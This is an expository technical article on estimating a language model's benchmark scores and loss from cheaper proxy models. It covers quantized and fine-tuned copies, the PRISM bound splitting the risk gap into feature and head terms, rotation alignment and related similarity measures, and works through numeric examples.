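# Predicting a language model's benchmark scores from a cheaper proxy model: methods, error bounds and the reliability of rankings

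## Targets, proxies, losses and scores

A proxy model is a language model that stands in for another model, the target, and usually takes less compute to train or run. Researchers and developers test the proxy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and use the result to estimate how the target would do. Some do this to check a compressed copy of a model before release, and others to choose training data for a large model that does not exist yet.

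The demand comes partly from the number of models. Anyone who has a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can make new models from them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it was made by further training, compressing or merging another model's weights. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, a type of add-on explained below, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). That study excluded LoRAs with no licence, unusual features or broken weights, and still had 958 for a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) describes developers with dozens of variants per base model, each of which has to be checked before release.

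Checking is expensive, especially on agent benchmarks, where the model works through each task in many steps. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *EarlyEval* that one pass over the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on prices from a public leaderboard in June 2026. Each price covers a single run of one configuration, and a team that is tuning an agent reruns the test after every change. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models on nine agent benchmarks at about $40,000.

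Training costs far more. The same article gives $50 million to $100 million for a frontier model. Even a model with 7 billion weights can cost over $50,000 to train once, according to a figure cited in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025). At that price, comparing ten candidate datasets at that size would cost over $500,000, not including the training of the final model.

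### Kinds of proxy

The target is the model whose loss or benchmark score one wants to know. Four kinds of model commonly take its place.

A compressed variant of the target model is the proxy most closely related to it. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the weights of Llama-3.1-70B take up 140 GB at 16 bits each and 35 GB at 4 bits, so the quantized model fits on one 80 GB graphics card instead of two. Distillation also produces compressed variants, by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, but the smaller model need not keep any of the original weights.

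A fine-tuned checkpoint is a saved state of the model during or after further training. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For example, a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 32, the rank Lin and Sun use, adds two thin matrices with 262,144 numbers in total.

Some proxies are smaller models that share the target's training data and recipe but none of its weights. Koh and colleagues use models with 1 billion weights to predict the results of models with 13 billion and 32 billion.

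A proxy may be an unrelated model from a different company. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemma-3 4B and Microsoft's Phi-2 as proxies, which it calls surrogates, to help test Meta's Llama-2 models.

The relationship between the proxy and the target limits what one can compare. A quantized copy has the same internal layout as its original, so one can compare their internal values one by one. If the proxy is an unrelated model, only the outputs may be comparable.

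Lin and Sun call the full-precision base model the target (T in their formulas) and its quantized or fine-tuned variant the proxy (P). This looks backwards to a developer about to release a 4-bit copy, who already has the base model's results and wants to predict the copy's. The naming doesn't affect the quantity they study, because the absolute difference between two losses is the same in either direction.

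### From a text to a loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes in two stages the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

The backbone is everything except the model's last linear layer. It turns the text into a feature vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries. The prediction head is that last layer. For each token in the vocabulary it holds 4,096 weights of its own, multiplies them with the feature vector entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so every position yields 128,256 logits. (The PRISM bound, Lin and Sun's upper limit on how far apart two models' losses can be, depends on this stage being plain multiplication and addition.)

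A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To write an answer, the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Cross-entropy measures how badly the probabilities fit the right answer. For one token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in units called nats. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, 0.9 costs 0.11, and 0.01 costs 4.6. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and there is no ceiling on the cost of being confidently wrong. The same quantity in terms of logits is

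loss = ln(sum of e^logit over all tokens) − logit of the correct token.

If the correct token in the small example has logit 2, the loss is 2.41 − 2 = 0.41 nats, which is also −ln 0.665.

For answers longer than one token, which most are, Lin and Sun use teacher forcing. They give the model the question with the correct answer attached and, in a single pass, collect the probability of each answer token given the correct tokens before it. The loss for the whole answer is the average loss over its tokens, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 has a loss of 0.40 nats. This is much faster than having the model write an answer. On 256 grade-school maths problems from the benchmark GSM8K, the teacher-forced pass took 8.9 seconds, while generating solutions took 556.7 seconds. The drawback is that a model that would have gone wrong in the third step of a solution is still given the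 correct third step before it predicts the fourth.

In statistics, risk is a model's expected loss over a distribution of questions. Researchers can't average over every possible question, so they average over a reference set, a sample of questions with known answers. Lin and Sun use 512 questions per benchmark in their quantization experiments.

The risk gap is the absolute difference between the target's risk and the proxy's. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the measured gap between Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-bit copy is 0.0002 nats, while the gap for a 2-bit copy is 0.37 nats. If the 2-bit copy has a higher risk than the original, as one would expect, the geometric mean of its probabilities for the correct answers is about 31% lower.

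Unlike a risk, a benchmark score is usually the share of questions that the model gets right, so each question counts as one or zero. On a question with two options, a model that assigns probability 0.51 to the right one earns the same point as a model that assigns it 0.99, though their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the model loses the point, but its loss rises by only 0.04.

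Often the exact figure matters less than the order: which of these variants suffered most? Spearman correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. One ranks the n items both ways, takes the difference d between each item's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Lin and Sun measured risk gaps on MMLU for five quantized copies of Llama-3.1-8B. We can use these gaps to test the guess that the damage from quantization simply follows the number of bits removed.

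| Copy | Rank by bits removed | Measured risk gap (nats) | Rank by risk gap | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0 |
| 6-bit | 2 | 0.0049 | 3 | 1 |
| 5-bit | 3 | 0.0045 | 2 | 1 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 0.0356 | 4 | 0 |
| 3-bit | 5 | 0.0808 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The two copies that changed places differ by 0.0004 nats, which could easily be noise, but a swap between copies 0.4 nats apart would have lowered ρ by the same amount. The effect of a swap also depends on the number of items. Among five items, one swap of neighbours lowers ρ by 0.1. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.991 over 16 agents, and with that many items it takes three separate swaps of neighbours to lower ρ from 1 to 0.991.

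### What the proxy's result is for

What can go wrong with a proxy depends on what people do with its result.

The simplest method is to report the proxy's score as the target's. A team might do this with a 4-bit copy because the full model needs more hardware. The resulting error is a bias, so adding questions does not reduce it. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3% at full precision and 92.1% at 4 bits, so the 4-bit copy understates the model's score by about three points. At 8 bits it scored 65.1%, which is strange because more bits should mean less damage. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models and found a negligible loss at 8 bits and a substantial one at 4, which varied from model to model. The low 8-bit score in the Finnish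 study probably comes from an 8-bit scheme that did not suit the model. Still, a team with only the 8-bit copy would have had no reason to doubt the 65.1%. Substitution therefore needs some outside limit on the bias, and a bound on the risk gap is one attempt to supply it, at least for losses.

A proxy's results can also serve as inputs to a fitted predictor rather than being used directly. Koh and colleagues evaluate a small and a large model at matching amounts of training data, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens, and fit a curve that predicts the large model's accuracy from the small model's result. This can work even if the small model does very poorly on the task, as long as the relation between the two holds. *PACE* (2026) uses a more general version, which predicts a model's average score on an expensive agent benchmark from its scores on selected questions from cheap benchmarks.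 The proxy there is a set of questions rather than a second model. Fitting can help a lot. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), loss on general web text ordered models by their benchmark performance with a Spearman correlation of only 0.36, while a fitted combination of several cheap measurements reached 0.81. A fitted predictor's error can be in either direction, and one estimates it by leaving some models or tasks out of the fit and predicting their results. That estimate is a poor guide to the error on a new model that is unlike anything in the fit.

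The proxy may instead only guide the choice of questions, with the estimate computed from the target's own losses on a smaller set. In active testing, the method that Berrada and colleagues scale up, a small surrogate identifies questions where the loss is likely to be high, and the sampling favours those. This alone would make the target look worse than it is, so the estimate weights each answer to compensate. Roughly, a question twice as likely to be selected counts half as much. With these weights the estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, provided that every question has some chance of selection. But with a poor surrogate the estimate varies more from one draw of questions to the next, so the target has to answer more of them to reach the same certainty. A model as remote from the target as Phi-2 is from Llama-2 can therefore be useful as a surrogate, even though its own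 score would be nearly worthless as a substitute for the target's.

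## The argument that bounds the gap between two models

A target model and its proxy can differ in their backbones and their prediction heads. Lin and Sun bound the gap between the two models' risks by changing one of these parts at a time. They use a third model, built from parts of both, and bound the difference between its risk and that of each original model.

### A model built from both

The third model has the proxy's backbone and the target's head. It turns a question into the proxy's feature vector, multiplies that vector by the alignment map W, and applies the target's head to the result. W is a rotation or reflection, included because two models can encode the same information in differently oriented coordinates. The hybrid risk is the third model's expected loss. A quantized or LoRA-tuned copy uses the same coordinates as the original, so for such copies Lin and Sun mostly set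 W to the identity matrix, which leaves the feature vector unchanged.

In the earlier example with three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the target's feature vector is (2, 1) and its head holds the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) for the three tokens. The proxy's feature vector is (1.5, 1.2), and its head holds (1.1, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0, 0). Suppose also that the first token is correct and that W changes nothing.

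| Model | Features from | Head from | Logits | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | target | target | 2, 1, 0 | 0.408 |
| Hybrid | proxy | target | 1.5, 1.2, 0 | 0.675 |
| Proxy | proxy | proxy | 1.65, 1.08, 0 | 0.564 |

Swapping the features raises the loss by 0.267, and swapping the head then lowers it by 0.111. The gap between target and proxy is 0.156, well under the 0.378 that the two changes add up to. It can never exceed that sum, because a detour is never shorter than the direct way. This is the triangle inequality, and for the risks it reads

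|R_T − R_P| ≤ |R_T − R_hybrid| + |R_hybrid − R_P|.

Each term on the right now involves a single change. The target and the hybrid share a head, so only their features differ. For a given head there is a maximum number of nats by which the loss can change per unit of distance that the features move. Multiplying this maximum by the typical distance between the target's features and the proxy's aligned features gives the feature alignment error, δ. The hybrid and the proxy start from the same features and differ only in how they turn them into logits. The loss changes by at most √2 nats per unit of distance between two lists of logits, and √2 times the typical distance is the head discrepancy, γ. ("Typical" means the root mean square in both cases.) The theorem follows:

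risk gap ≤ δ + γ.

The bound holds for any matrix W of the right size, because neither step of the argument uses the fact that W is a rotation. A badly chosen W makes the bound larger, but it still holds. Lin and Sun restrict W to rotations so that they can split δ into a part for scale and a part for shape.

Neither δ nor γ depends on the correct answer, since both are maximum rates that allow for any token being the correct one. For one-token answers, one could therefore compute the bound without an answer key. But the bound also has to hold for the worst possible key, which is one reason it is far above the measured gap.

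### Older versions of the same step

Comparing two things through a third is a standard step in the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and applied to a new user's. The new user has labelled few or no messages, so there are too few labels to simply count the filter's mistakes.

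Ben-David and colleagues compare the filter with a reference classifier, the one with the lowest combined error on both kinds of email. If two classifiers each differ from a third on only a few messages, they can't differ from each other on many. Ben-David and colleagues use this to show that the filter's error on the new email is at most its error on the old email, plus a measure of how different the two sets of unlabelled messages are, plus the reference classifier's combined error. That last term can't be measured without labels for the new email, so one has to assume that some classifier does well on both.

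Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, prove a similar bound for any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Cross-entropy has neither property. For example, if the right answer is certain and a model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats, but swapping the two distributions makes it infinite. Lin and Sun avoid needing these properties by applying the triangle inequality to the three risks, which are ordinary numbers. This approach requires a separate argument about how fast the loss can change.

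*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) uses the term "proxy risk" with a different meaning. The paper estimates a classifier's error on new, unlabelled data by using other models, called check models, in place of the missing labels. The proxy risk is the largest share of the new data on which any check model disagrees with the classifier. By the triangle inequality, the classifier's true error is at most the proxy risk plus the error of the best check model. If the proxy risk is 12% and the best check model is wrong on 3% of the data, the classifier is wrong on at most 15%.

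Nobody knows the 3% without labels, so in practice Chuang and colleagues report only the proxy risk, which is an estimate rather than a guarantee. In their tests on object-recognition models trained without adaptation to the new images, the estimates were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 28.1 points for an estimate based on the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. On handwritten and printed digits, the average errors were 7.3 and 45.0 points.

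A classifier looks better than it is when the check model makes the same mistakes, because the two then agree on wrong answers. To address this, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, use a varied group of check models. They mark the inputs on which most of the group disagrees with the classifier as probable errors, train a new group to disagree with the classifier on those inputs, and repeat. On the image dataset iWildCam, one version of this method cut the estimation error by at least 70% compared with existing methods.

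Shared mistakes do not invalidate the PRISM bound in this way. If the target and the proxy fail on the same questions, their risks are close, and a small bound is correct. But the bound covers only the difference between the two risks, so to bound the target's own risk, one has to add the proxy's risk, measured against the correct answers.

### What the models must have in common

The proof requires a linear head, which almost all current language models have. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), a study of how the head affects training, starts from the same division into a backbone and a linear layer. The proof also covers heads that add a constant to each logit, if one appends a 1 to every feature vector and treats the constant as its weight. A model that applied a further nonlinear function to its logits would need a new derivation of both maximum rates.

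Lin and Sun also assume that both models have feature vectors of the same length. Their experiments don't test this assumption, because all seven target models have 4,096 features and every proxy is a modified copy of its target. A smaller model usually has fewer features, so the assumption seems to rule it out as a proxy.

The theorem also applies when the two models have different numbers of features, although the following derivation is not in the paper. Suppose the proxy has 2,048 features and the target has 4,096. We can append 2,048 zeros to each of the proxy's feature vectors and to its head's weight vector for each token. This adds only products of zero and zero to each logit, so the logits, probabilities and losses stay the same. The padded proxy is a backbone with a linear head and 4,096 features, so the theorem applies to it, and its risk equals the original proxy's risk. If the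 target has fewer features than the proxy, we pad the target instead.

Padding can't make the bound small. The alignment map becomes essential because the features of two separately trained models don't correspond by position. However the padded features are rotated, they span at most 2,048 directions, and any part of the target's features outside that span counts in full towards δ. If the target's features were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, half of their squared length would lie outside. Real features are less evenly spread, so the part outside would be smaller, but I would still expect a large δ.

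Some evidence suggests that hybrids of unequal models can work. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) starts a computation in the layers of one model, passes it through a learned map, and finishes it in the layers of another model from the same family, which may be wider. Next-token prediction stayed close to normal, though a linear map did not recover the larger model's full performance. These maps can stretch features as well as rotate them, so we can't infer from the results how large δ would be under a rotation alone.

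A shared vocabulary is a stricter requirement. To compute γ, one subtracts the proxy's weights for each token from the target's weights for the same token, which makes no sense if the token exists in only one of the models. Padding fails here. A token with zero weights gets a logit of zero, and a logit of zero still earns a share of the probability. Adding such a token to the example with logits 2, 1 and 0 lowers the first token's probability from 0.665 to 0.610. (If two models have the same tokens in a different order, one can simply reorder them.)

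Features are also hard to compare when the two models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. One tokenizer may cut a word into one token and the other into three, which leaves no matching positions at which to compare feature vectors. The risk gap becomes hard to interpret too, because the loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose two models give the same answer the same probability, with a total loss of 6 nats. If one tokenizer cuts the answer into three tokens and the other into four, the average losses are 2 and 1.5 nats, and the models appear to differ by half a nat.

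The usual fix for different vocabularies is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces this practice through several well-known datasets and models, but also cites a warning from the makers of Paloma, an evaluation suite, that it only partly corrects for the difference. At best, dividing by bytes puts two measured losses on one scale. The proof still requires matching positions and matching tokens, so Llama-3.1-8B, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, can't serve as a proxy for Qwen3-8B, with 151,936, even though both have 4,096 features.

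### What one needs access to

Computing the bound requires both models' feature vectors on every reference question and the weights of both heads. If either model is available only through a paid interface, only its developer can do the calculation.

The bound also requires running the target, which a proxy is usually meant to avoid. Running each model on the reference set produces both its features and its losses, and the difference between the two average losses is the measured risk gap. Lin and Sun acknowledge that measuring the gap on a full reference set therefore takes no extra model runs. They value the bound mainly for showing which part of a model has changed and for ordering variants when there are very few reference questions.

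Computing the bound for many variants of one base model takes modest compute and storage, because the target runs only once per benchmark and its stored features can be compared with those of every variant. For 512 one-token answers, the stored features are 2.1 million numbers, or about 4 MB at 16 bits each. The bound can't help someone choose training data for a large model that does not exist yet, because computing it requires running that model.

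### Whole answers, and answers the proxy wrote

The proof treats each feature vector separately, so it applies equally whether the vectors come from many questions or from successive positions in one answer. Under teacher forcing, a model produces one feature vector for each answer token, and Lin and Sun stack these vectors as rows of one table. Each question in MMLU or the science benchmark ARC adds one row. Each question in the question-answering benchmarks SQuAD and TriviaQA adds one to five, and each worked solution in GSM8K adds many more.

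Strictly speaking, however, the theorem covers a set of answers of different lengths only if the risk and the feature statistics use the same weights. Lin and Sun weight every answer equally in the risk but every token equally in the feature statistics, which gives long answers more weight. This mismatch is simple to fix, and because the bound is so loose, it is unlikely to have changed any of their results.

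The bound works with any text that both models can score, including incorrect answers and text that the proxy wrote. Using the proxy's own text partly answers the objection that teacher forcing hides a model's early mistakes, because the proxy's mistakes become part of the text that both models score. Lin and Sun tested this with 12 variants of Llama-3.1-8B. Each variant continued 100 GSM8K prompts by up to 128 tokens, always choosing its most probable token, and then the variant and the original model both scored the result. The bound ordered the variants by their gaps almost as well as under teacher forcing, with a Spearman correlation of 0.947 compared with 0.958.

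Here, though, the gap mostly measures how improbable the proxy's choices are under the target, because the proxy has a low loss on its own text by construction. It doesn't measure whether the solution is right. Each variant also has its own text, so the gaps of two variants are computed on different tokens. And the target never generates any text, so the gap still doesn't reflect the target's own early mistakes.

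### From the reference set to new questions

The bound holds on the reference set with no margin of error and no probability of failure, because every step of the proof works for an average over 512 questions as well as for an expectation over infinitely many. The measured gap was within the bound in all 360 comparisons that Lin and Sun checked. This is a useful check on their code, but the theorem guarantees it, so it isn't evidence about questions outside the set.

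For those, they add a term. Suppose the N reference questions are independent draws from some larger population of questions, and let p be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − p,

risk gap in the population ≤ δ + γ + b × sqrt(2 ln(2/p) / N),

where δ and γ are the values measured on the reference set. N counts questions and not tokens, because the tokens of one answer are not independent of each other. The constant b is the largest difference between the two models' losses on any single question that could come up. With p at 5%, the added term is 0.12b for 512 questions and 0.96b for eight. Getting it down to 0.01b takes about 74,000.

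Sampling can't establish b, the largest difference between the two models' losses, because the next question may produce a larger difference than any seen so far. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single case can make b large. If the target gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and the proxy gives it one in a million, their losses differ by 13.7 nats. Lin and Sun give a formula that limits b, but it contains the greatest distance between the two models' features over all possible inputs, which nobody can observe either. A generous estimate of that distance makes the limit too large to be useful. Feature vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have a typical length of 139, so two of them pointing in opposite directions are 278 apart. At that model's maximum rate of 2.61 nats per unit of distance, b could be as large as 725 nats.

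A better solution is to change the loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, mix each of the model's probabilities with a small uniform one, so that no token has a probability near zero. With equal parts of both and Llama's vocabulary, all losses fall within a range of 11.8 nats, so b is at most 11.8. The mixing never makes the loss more sensitive to the logits, so δ + γ still limits the gap in the smoothed loss. The added term is now known, but it is still large. It is 1.4 nats for 512 questions, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100,000 questions. The measured gap for a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU was 0.036.

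Anyone who has run both models can also replace δ + γ with the measured gap and add the same term to it. The resulting bound is never looser, because the measured gap is never larger than δ + γ. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make a similar point about their own bound, which uses a proxy to limit a model's loss on new text. Their proxy is the same model with the values at one layer replaced by an approximate reconstruction. For Llama-3-8B and about 5,000 text samples, the bound through the proxy is 8.24 bits per token, while a standard bound applied directly to the model is 5.59. They use the proxy because they want to know how much the reconstruction preserves, which the direct bound doesn't measure.

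## The feature part: differences in scale and shape

The feature alignment error, δ, is a maximum rate of change in the loss multiplied by the typical distance between the two models' features. The rate depends only on the target's head. Lin and Sun split the distance into a difference in scale and a difference in shape.

### How fast the loss can change

The gradient of a token's loss with respect to the feature vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. Calculus gives

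gradient = (probability-weighted average of all tokens' weight vectors) − (weight vector of the correct token).

Because the probabilities add up to 1, one can rewrite this as a sum over the wrong tokens:

gradient = sum over wrong tokens of p_j × (h_j − h_y),

where p_j is the probability of token j, h_j is its weight vector, and y is the correct token. The probabilities of the wrong tokens add up to at most 1, so the gradient can't be longer than the longest of the differences h_j − h_y. Any token could be the correct one, so the overall maximum is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two tokens. This maximum is K_feat.

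In the three-token example, the head's weight vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The first two are the furthest apart, so K_feat is √2, or 1.41. At the target's features, (2, 1), the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245), and its length is only 0.41. The proxy's features, (1.5, 1.2), are 0.54 away from the target's. The gradient's length never exceeds K_feat on the straight line between them, so the loss can change by at most 1.41 × 0.54 = 0.76 nats. It actually changed by 0.267 nats.

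Averaging over many tokens gives K_feat times the mean distance. Lin and Sun then replace the mean with the root mean square, which is never smaller and is easier to split into parts.

The usual constant is much larger than K_feat because it is the product of separate bounds on the loss and the head. The first is √2, the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the logits. The second is the head's spectral norm, the most that the head can stretch a difference in features. The usual constant is 133.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with a K_feat of 2.61, and 220.9 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 3.46.

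Changes in the logits that don't affect the probabilities can inflate the usual constant. Adding 1 to all 128,256 of Llama's logits leaves every probability unchanged but moves the list of logits by √128,256, or about 358 units. If all the weight vectors shared a component of length 0.26, that component alone would be enough to produce the 133.8. K_feat excludes such a component because it cancels when one weight vector is subtracted from another.

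### Scale and shape

Two vectors can be far apart because their lengths differ or because they point in different directions. The law of cosines separates the two causes:

squared distance = (difference in length)² + 2 × (product of lengths) × (1 − cosine of the angle).

The target's features in the example, (2, 1), have length 2.24, and the proxy's have length 1.92. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.978. The squared distance between them is 0.29, of which 0.10 comes from the difference in length and 0.19 from the angle.

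The same identity holds for a whole reference set:

mean squared distance = (ρ_T − ρ_P)² + 2ρ_Tρ_P(1 − Ω).

Here ρ_T and ρ_P are the typical (root mean square) lengths of the target's and the proxy's feature vectors. Ω measures how similarly the two sets of vectors are arranged. It is the average dot product of each target vector with its matching proxy vector, divided by ρ_Tρ_P. This is the cosine of the angle between the two feature tables when each is read as one long vector, so it equals 1 if the tables are the same up to a single scale factor. The first term on the right of the identity is the scale term and the second is the shape term.

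For the 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU (Q2_K in the naming of its file format), ρ is 138.95 for the target and 143.86 for the copy, and Ω is 0.7751. The calculation of δ runs as follows:

- scale term: (138.95 − 143.86)² = 24
- shape term: 2 × 138.95 × 143.86 × (1 − 0.7751) = 8,991
- typical distance: √(24 + 8,991) = 94.9
- δ: 2.61 × 94.9 = 248 nats.

The feature vectors have moved by about two thirds of their original length, mostly by changing direction. If the scale alone had changed, δ would be 13 nats. With the usual constant in place of K_feat, it would be about 12,700.

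The next table compares this copy with others. The two terms follow from Lin and Sun's rounded figures.

| Proxy | Benchmark | ρ_T | ρ_P | Ω | Scale term | Shape term | δ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8-bit | MMLU | 138.95 | 139.17 | 0.9989 | 0.05 | 43 | 17 |
| Llama, 4-bit | MMLU | 138.95 | 140.35 | 0.9765 | 2 | 917 | 79 |
| Llama, 2-bit | MMLU | 138.95 | 143.86 | 0.7751 | 24 | 8,991 | 248 |
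| Qwen, 2-bit | MMLU | 332.95 | 336.96 | 0.9815 | 16 | 4,151 | 223 |
| Qwen, 2-bit | GSM8K | 273.35 | 318.23 | 0.9462 | 2,014 | 9,360 | 369 |

Shape accounts for nearly all the distance in most of these cases. The exception is the 2-bit Qwen copy on GSM8K, whose features grew by 16%, so the scale term makes up 18% of the squared distance.

Ω alone is a poor basis for comparing different target models. On MMLU, the 2-bit Qwen copy has a larger measured risk gap than the 2-bit Llama copy (0.45 nats compared with 0.37), even though its Ω is much higher (0.98 compared with 0.78). Qwen's feature vectors are more than twice as long, so a small change in direction moves them a long way. They may also share a large common component, which would push Ω towards 1 because Lin and Sun don't subtract the average feature vector before computing Ω.

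The scale term measures only a change in the overall typical length of the feature vectors. Suppose two feature vectors of length 1 keep their directions, but one grows to 1.2 and the other shrinks to 0.75. The typical length is still 1, so the scale term is zero and the whole change counts as shape, with Ω at 0.97.

Fine-tuning also mostly changes the features' shape, though whether it makes them longer or shorter can differ between tasks. When Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, its features became longer on all five test benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, made them shorter on ARC and MMLU. Qwen's features became shorter in nine of the ten combinations of training task and test benchmark. In one of these, where Qwen was trained on BBQ and tested on SQuAD, Ω stayed at 0.9985 and the scale term was about half as large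 as the shape term.

Some evidence suggests that changes in shape help cause the damage rather than just accompany it. Lin and Sun repeated the TruthfulQA fine-tuning with a penalty on 1 − Ω, computed on 32 reference texts. The penalty reduced the average risk gap on the five test benchmarks from 0.843 to 0.681 nats, while using the same texts as ordinary training data reduced it to 0.764. Slower training does not fully explain the improvement, because in a separate comparison the penalised model had a lower loss on the fine-tuning task than models trained with several other methods for reducing forgetting. In the three settings where features had drifted little to begin with, the penalty changed the average gap by less than 10%, and in one of them the gap ended slightly higher.

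### Choosing the alignment map

Ω depends on the alignment map W. Rotations preserve lengths, so ρ_P and the scale term are the same for every choice of W. The best rotation is therefore the one that maximizes Ω. Finding it is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.

Calculating W starts with a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the sum, over all scored tokens, of the target's i-th feature times the proxy's j-th feature. Singular value decomposition factors this table into a rotation, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation. Dropping the stretches and combining the two rotations in reverse gives W. The stretch factors, called singular values, add up to the largest possible sum of dot products, so they also give the best Ω.

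For example, suppose the target's features on two questions are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the proxy's are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The proxy's features are the target's rotated by a quarter turn. Under the identity, each target vector is at right angles to the matching proxy vector, so Ω is 0. The singular values are 4 and 1. Their sum, 5, equals the number of questions times ρ_Tρ_P, so the best rotation gives an Ω of 1.

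If the proxy's features were (1, 0) and (0, 2) instead, no rotation would match them to the target's, and Ω would be at most 0.8. A general linear map could match them perfectly by doubling the first coordinate and halving the second, which would reduce δ to zero. This would hide the distortion that the shape term is supposed to measure. A general map can also hide a difference in scale this way. The difference would move into the head discrepancy, γ.

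*StateBridge* (2026), which passes one model's internal states to another, prefers a rotation for a similar reason. A general linear map can distort the distances between a model's states even if it reproduces each state with little error.

Mild quantization barely rotates the features as a whole, so the best rotation is close to the identity, Lin and Sun's default. With heavier quantization, Ω under the identity falls below the best possible Ω. The identity is then arguably the better choice because it lets Ω reflect real damage: if the copy's features have rotated and its head has not rotated with them, the head will produce different logits.

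### Similarity scores that do not bound a loss

Several older measures also compare two models' features. One of the most widely used is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖),

where A and B are the two models' feature tables after subtracting each column's average, Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0, for no shared linear structure, to 1.

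SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) first reduces each table to the directions in which the features vary most. It then finds the weighted combination of one model's remaining features that correlates most strongly with a weighted combination of the other's, then a second such pair, and so on. The score is the average correlation across these pairs.

Shape metrics are the measures most similar to δ. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) describes them as rotating one set of feature vectors to fit the other, then measuring the distance or angle that remains. If W is the best rotation, Lin and Sun's typical distance is essentially a distance of this type. Lin and Sun add the split into scale and shape, and the factor K_feat, which converts the distance into a limit in nats.

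CKA and SVCCA can't provide such a limit because they disregard changes that affect the loss. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out that rotating all the features or scaling them by one factor doesn't change CKA, and that SVCCA stays the same even under a general invertible linear map. In the three-token example, the target has a loss of 0.41 nats. Doubling all its features while keeping its head would reduce the loss to 0.14, and reversing their signs would raise it to 2.41. CKA would report a perfect similarity of 1 in both cases. (This does not stop CKA and SVCCA from ordering variants of one model well.)

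In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove that a small Procrustes distance implies similar optimal readouts, meaning linear layers fitted to each model's features for some task. But a deployed language model has a fixed head, which would produce errors if the features rotated, even though a newly fitted readout could rotate with them.

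### Are separately trained models rotations of each other?

The features of two separately trained models may differ by more than a rotation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that if two models give identical probabilities for every text, their features are related by an invertible linear map, provided the features and weight vectors span the whole space. This map can stretch as well as rotate, because an inverse stretch in the head's weights leaves the logits unchanged.

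Suppose a second model multiplies the first feature in the three-token example by 10 and divides the second by 10, and its head does the reverse. Its features are then (20, 0.1) instead of (2, 1), but the logits are still 2, 1 and 0, so the two models behave identically and the risk gap is zero. However, the feature vectors have lengths of 20 and 2.24, and rotation doesn't change length, so δ is at least 1.41 × 17.8 = 25 nats. A large δ between separately trained models is therefore not evidence that their losses differ.

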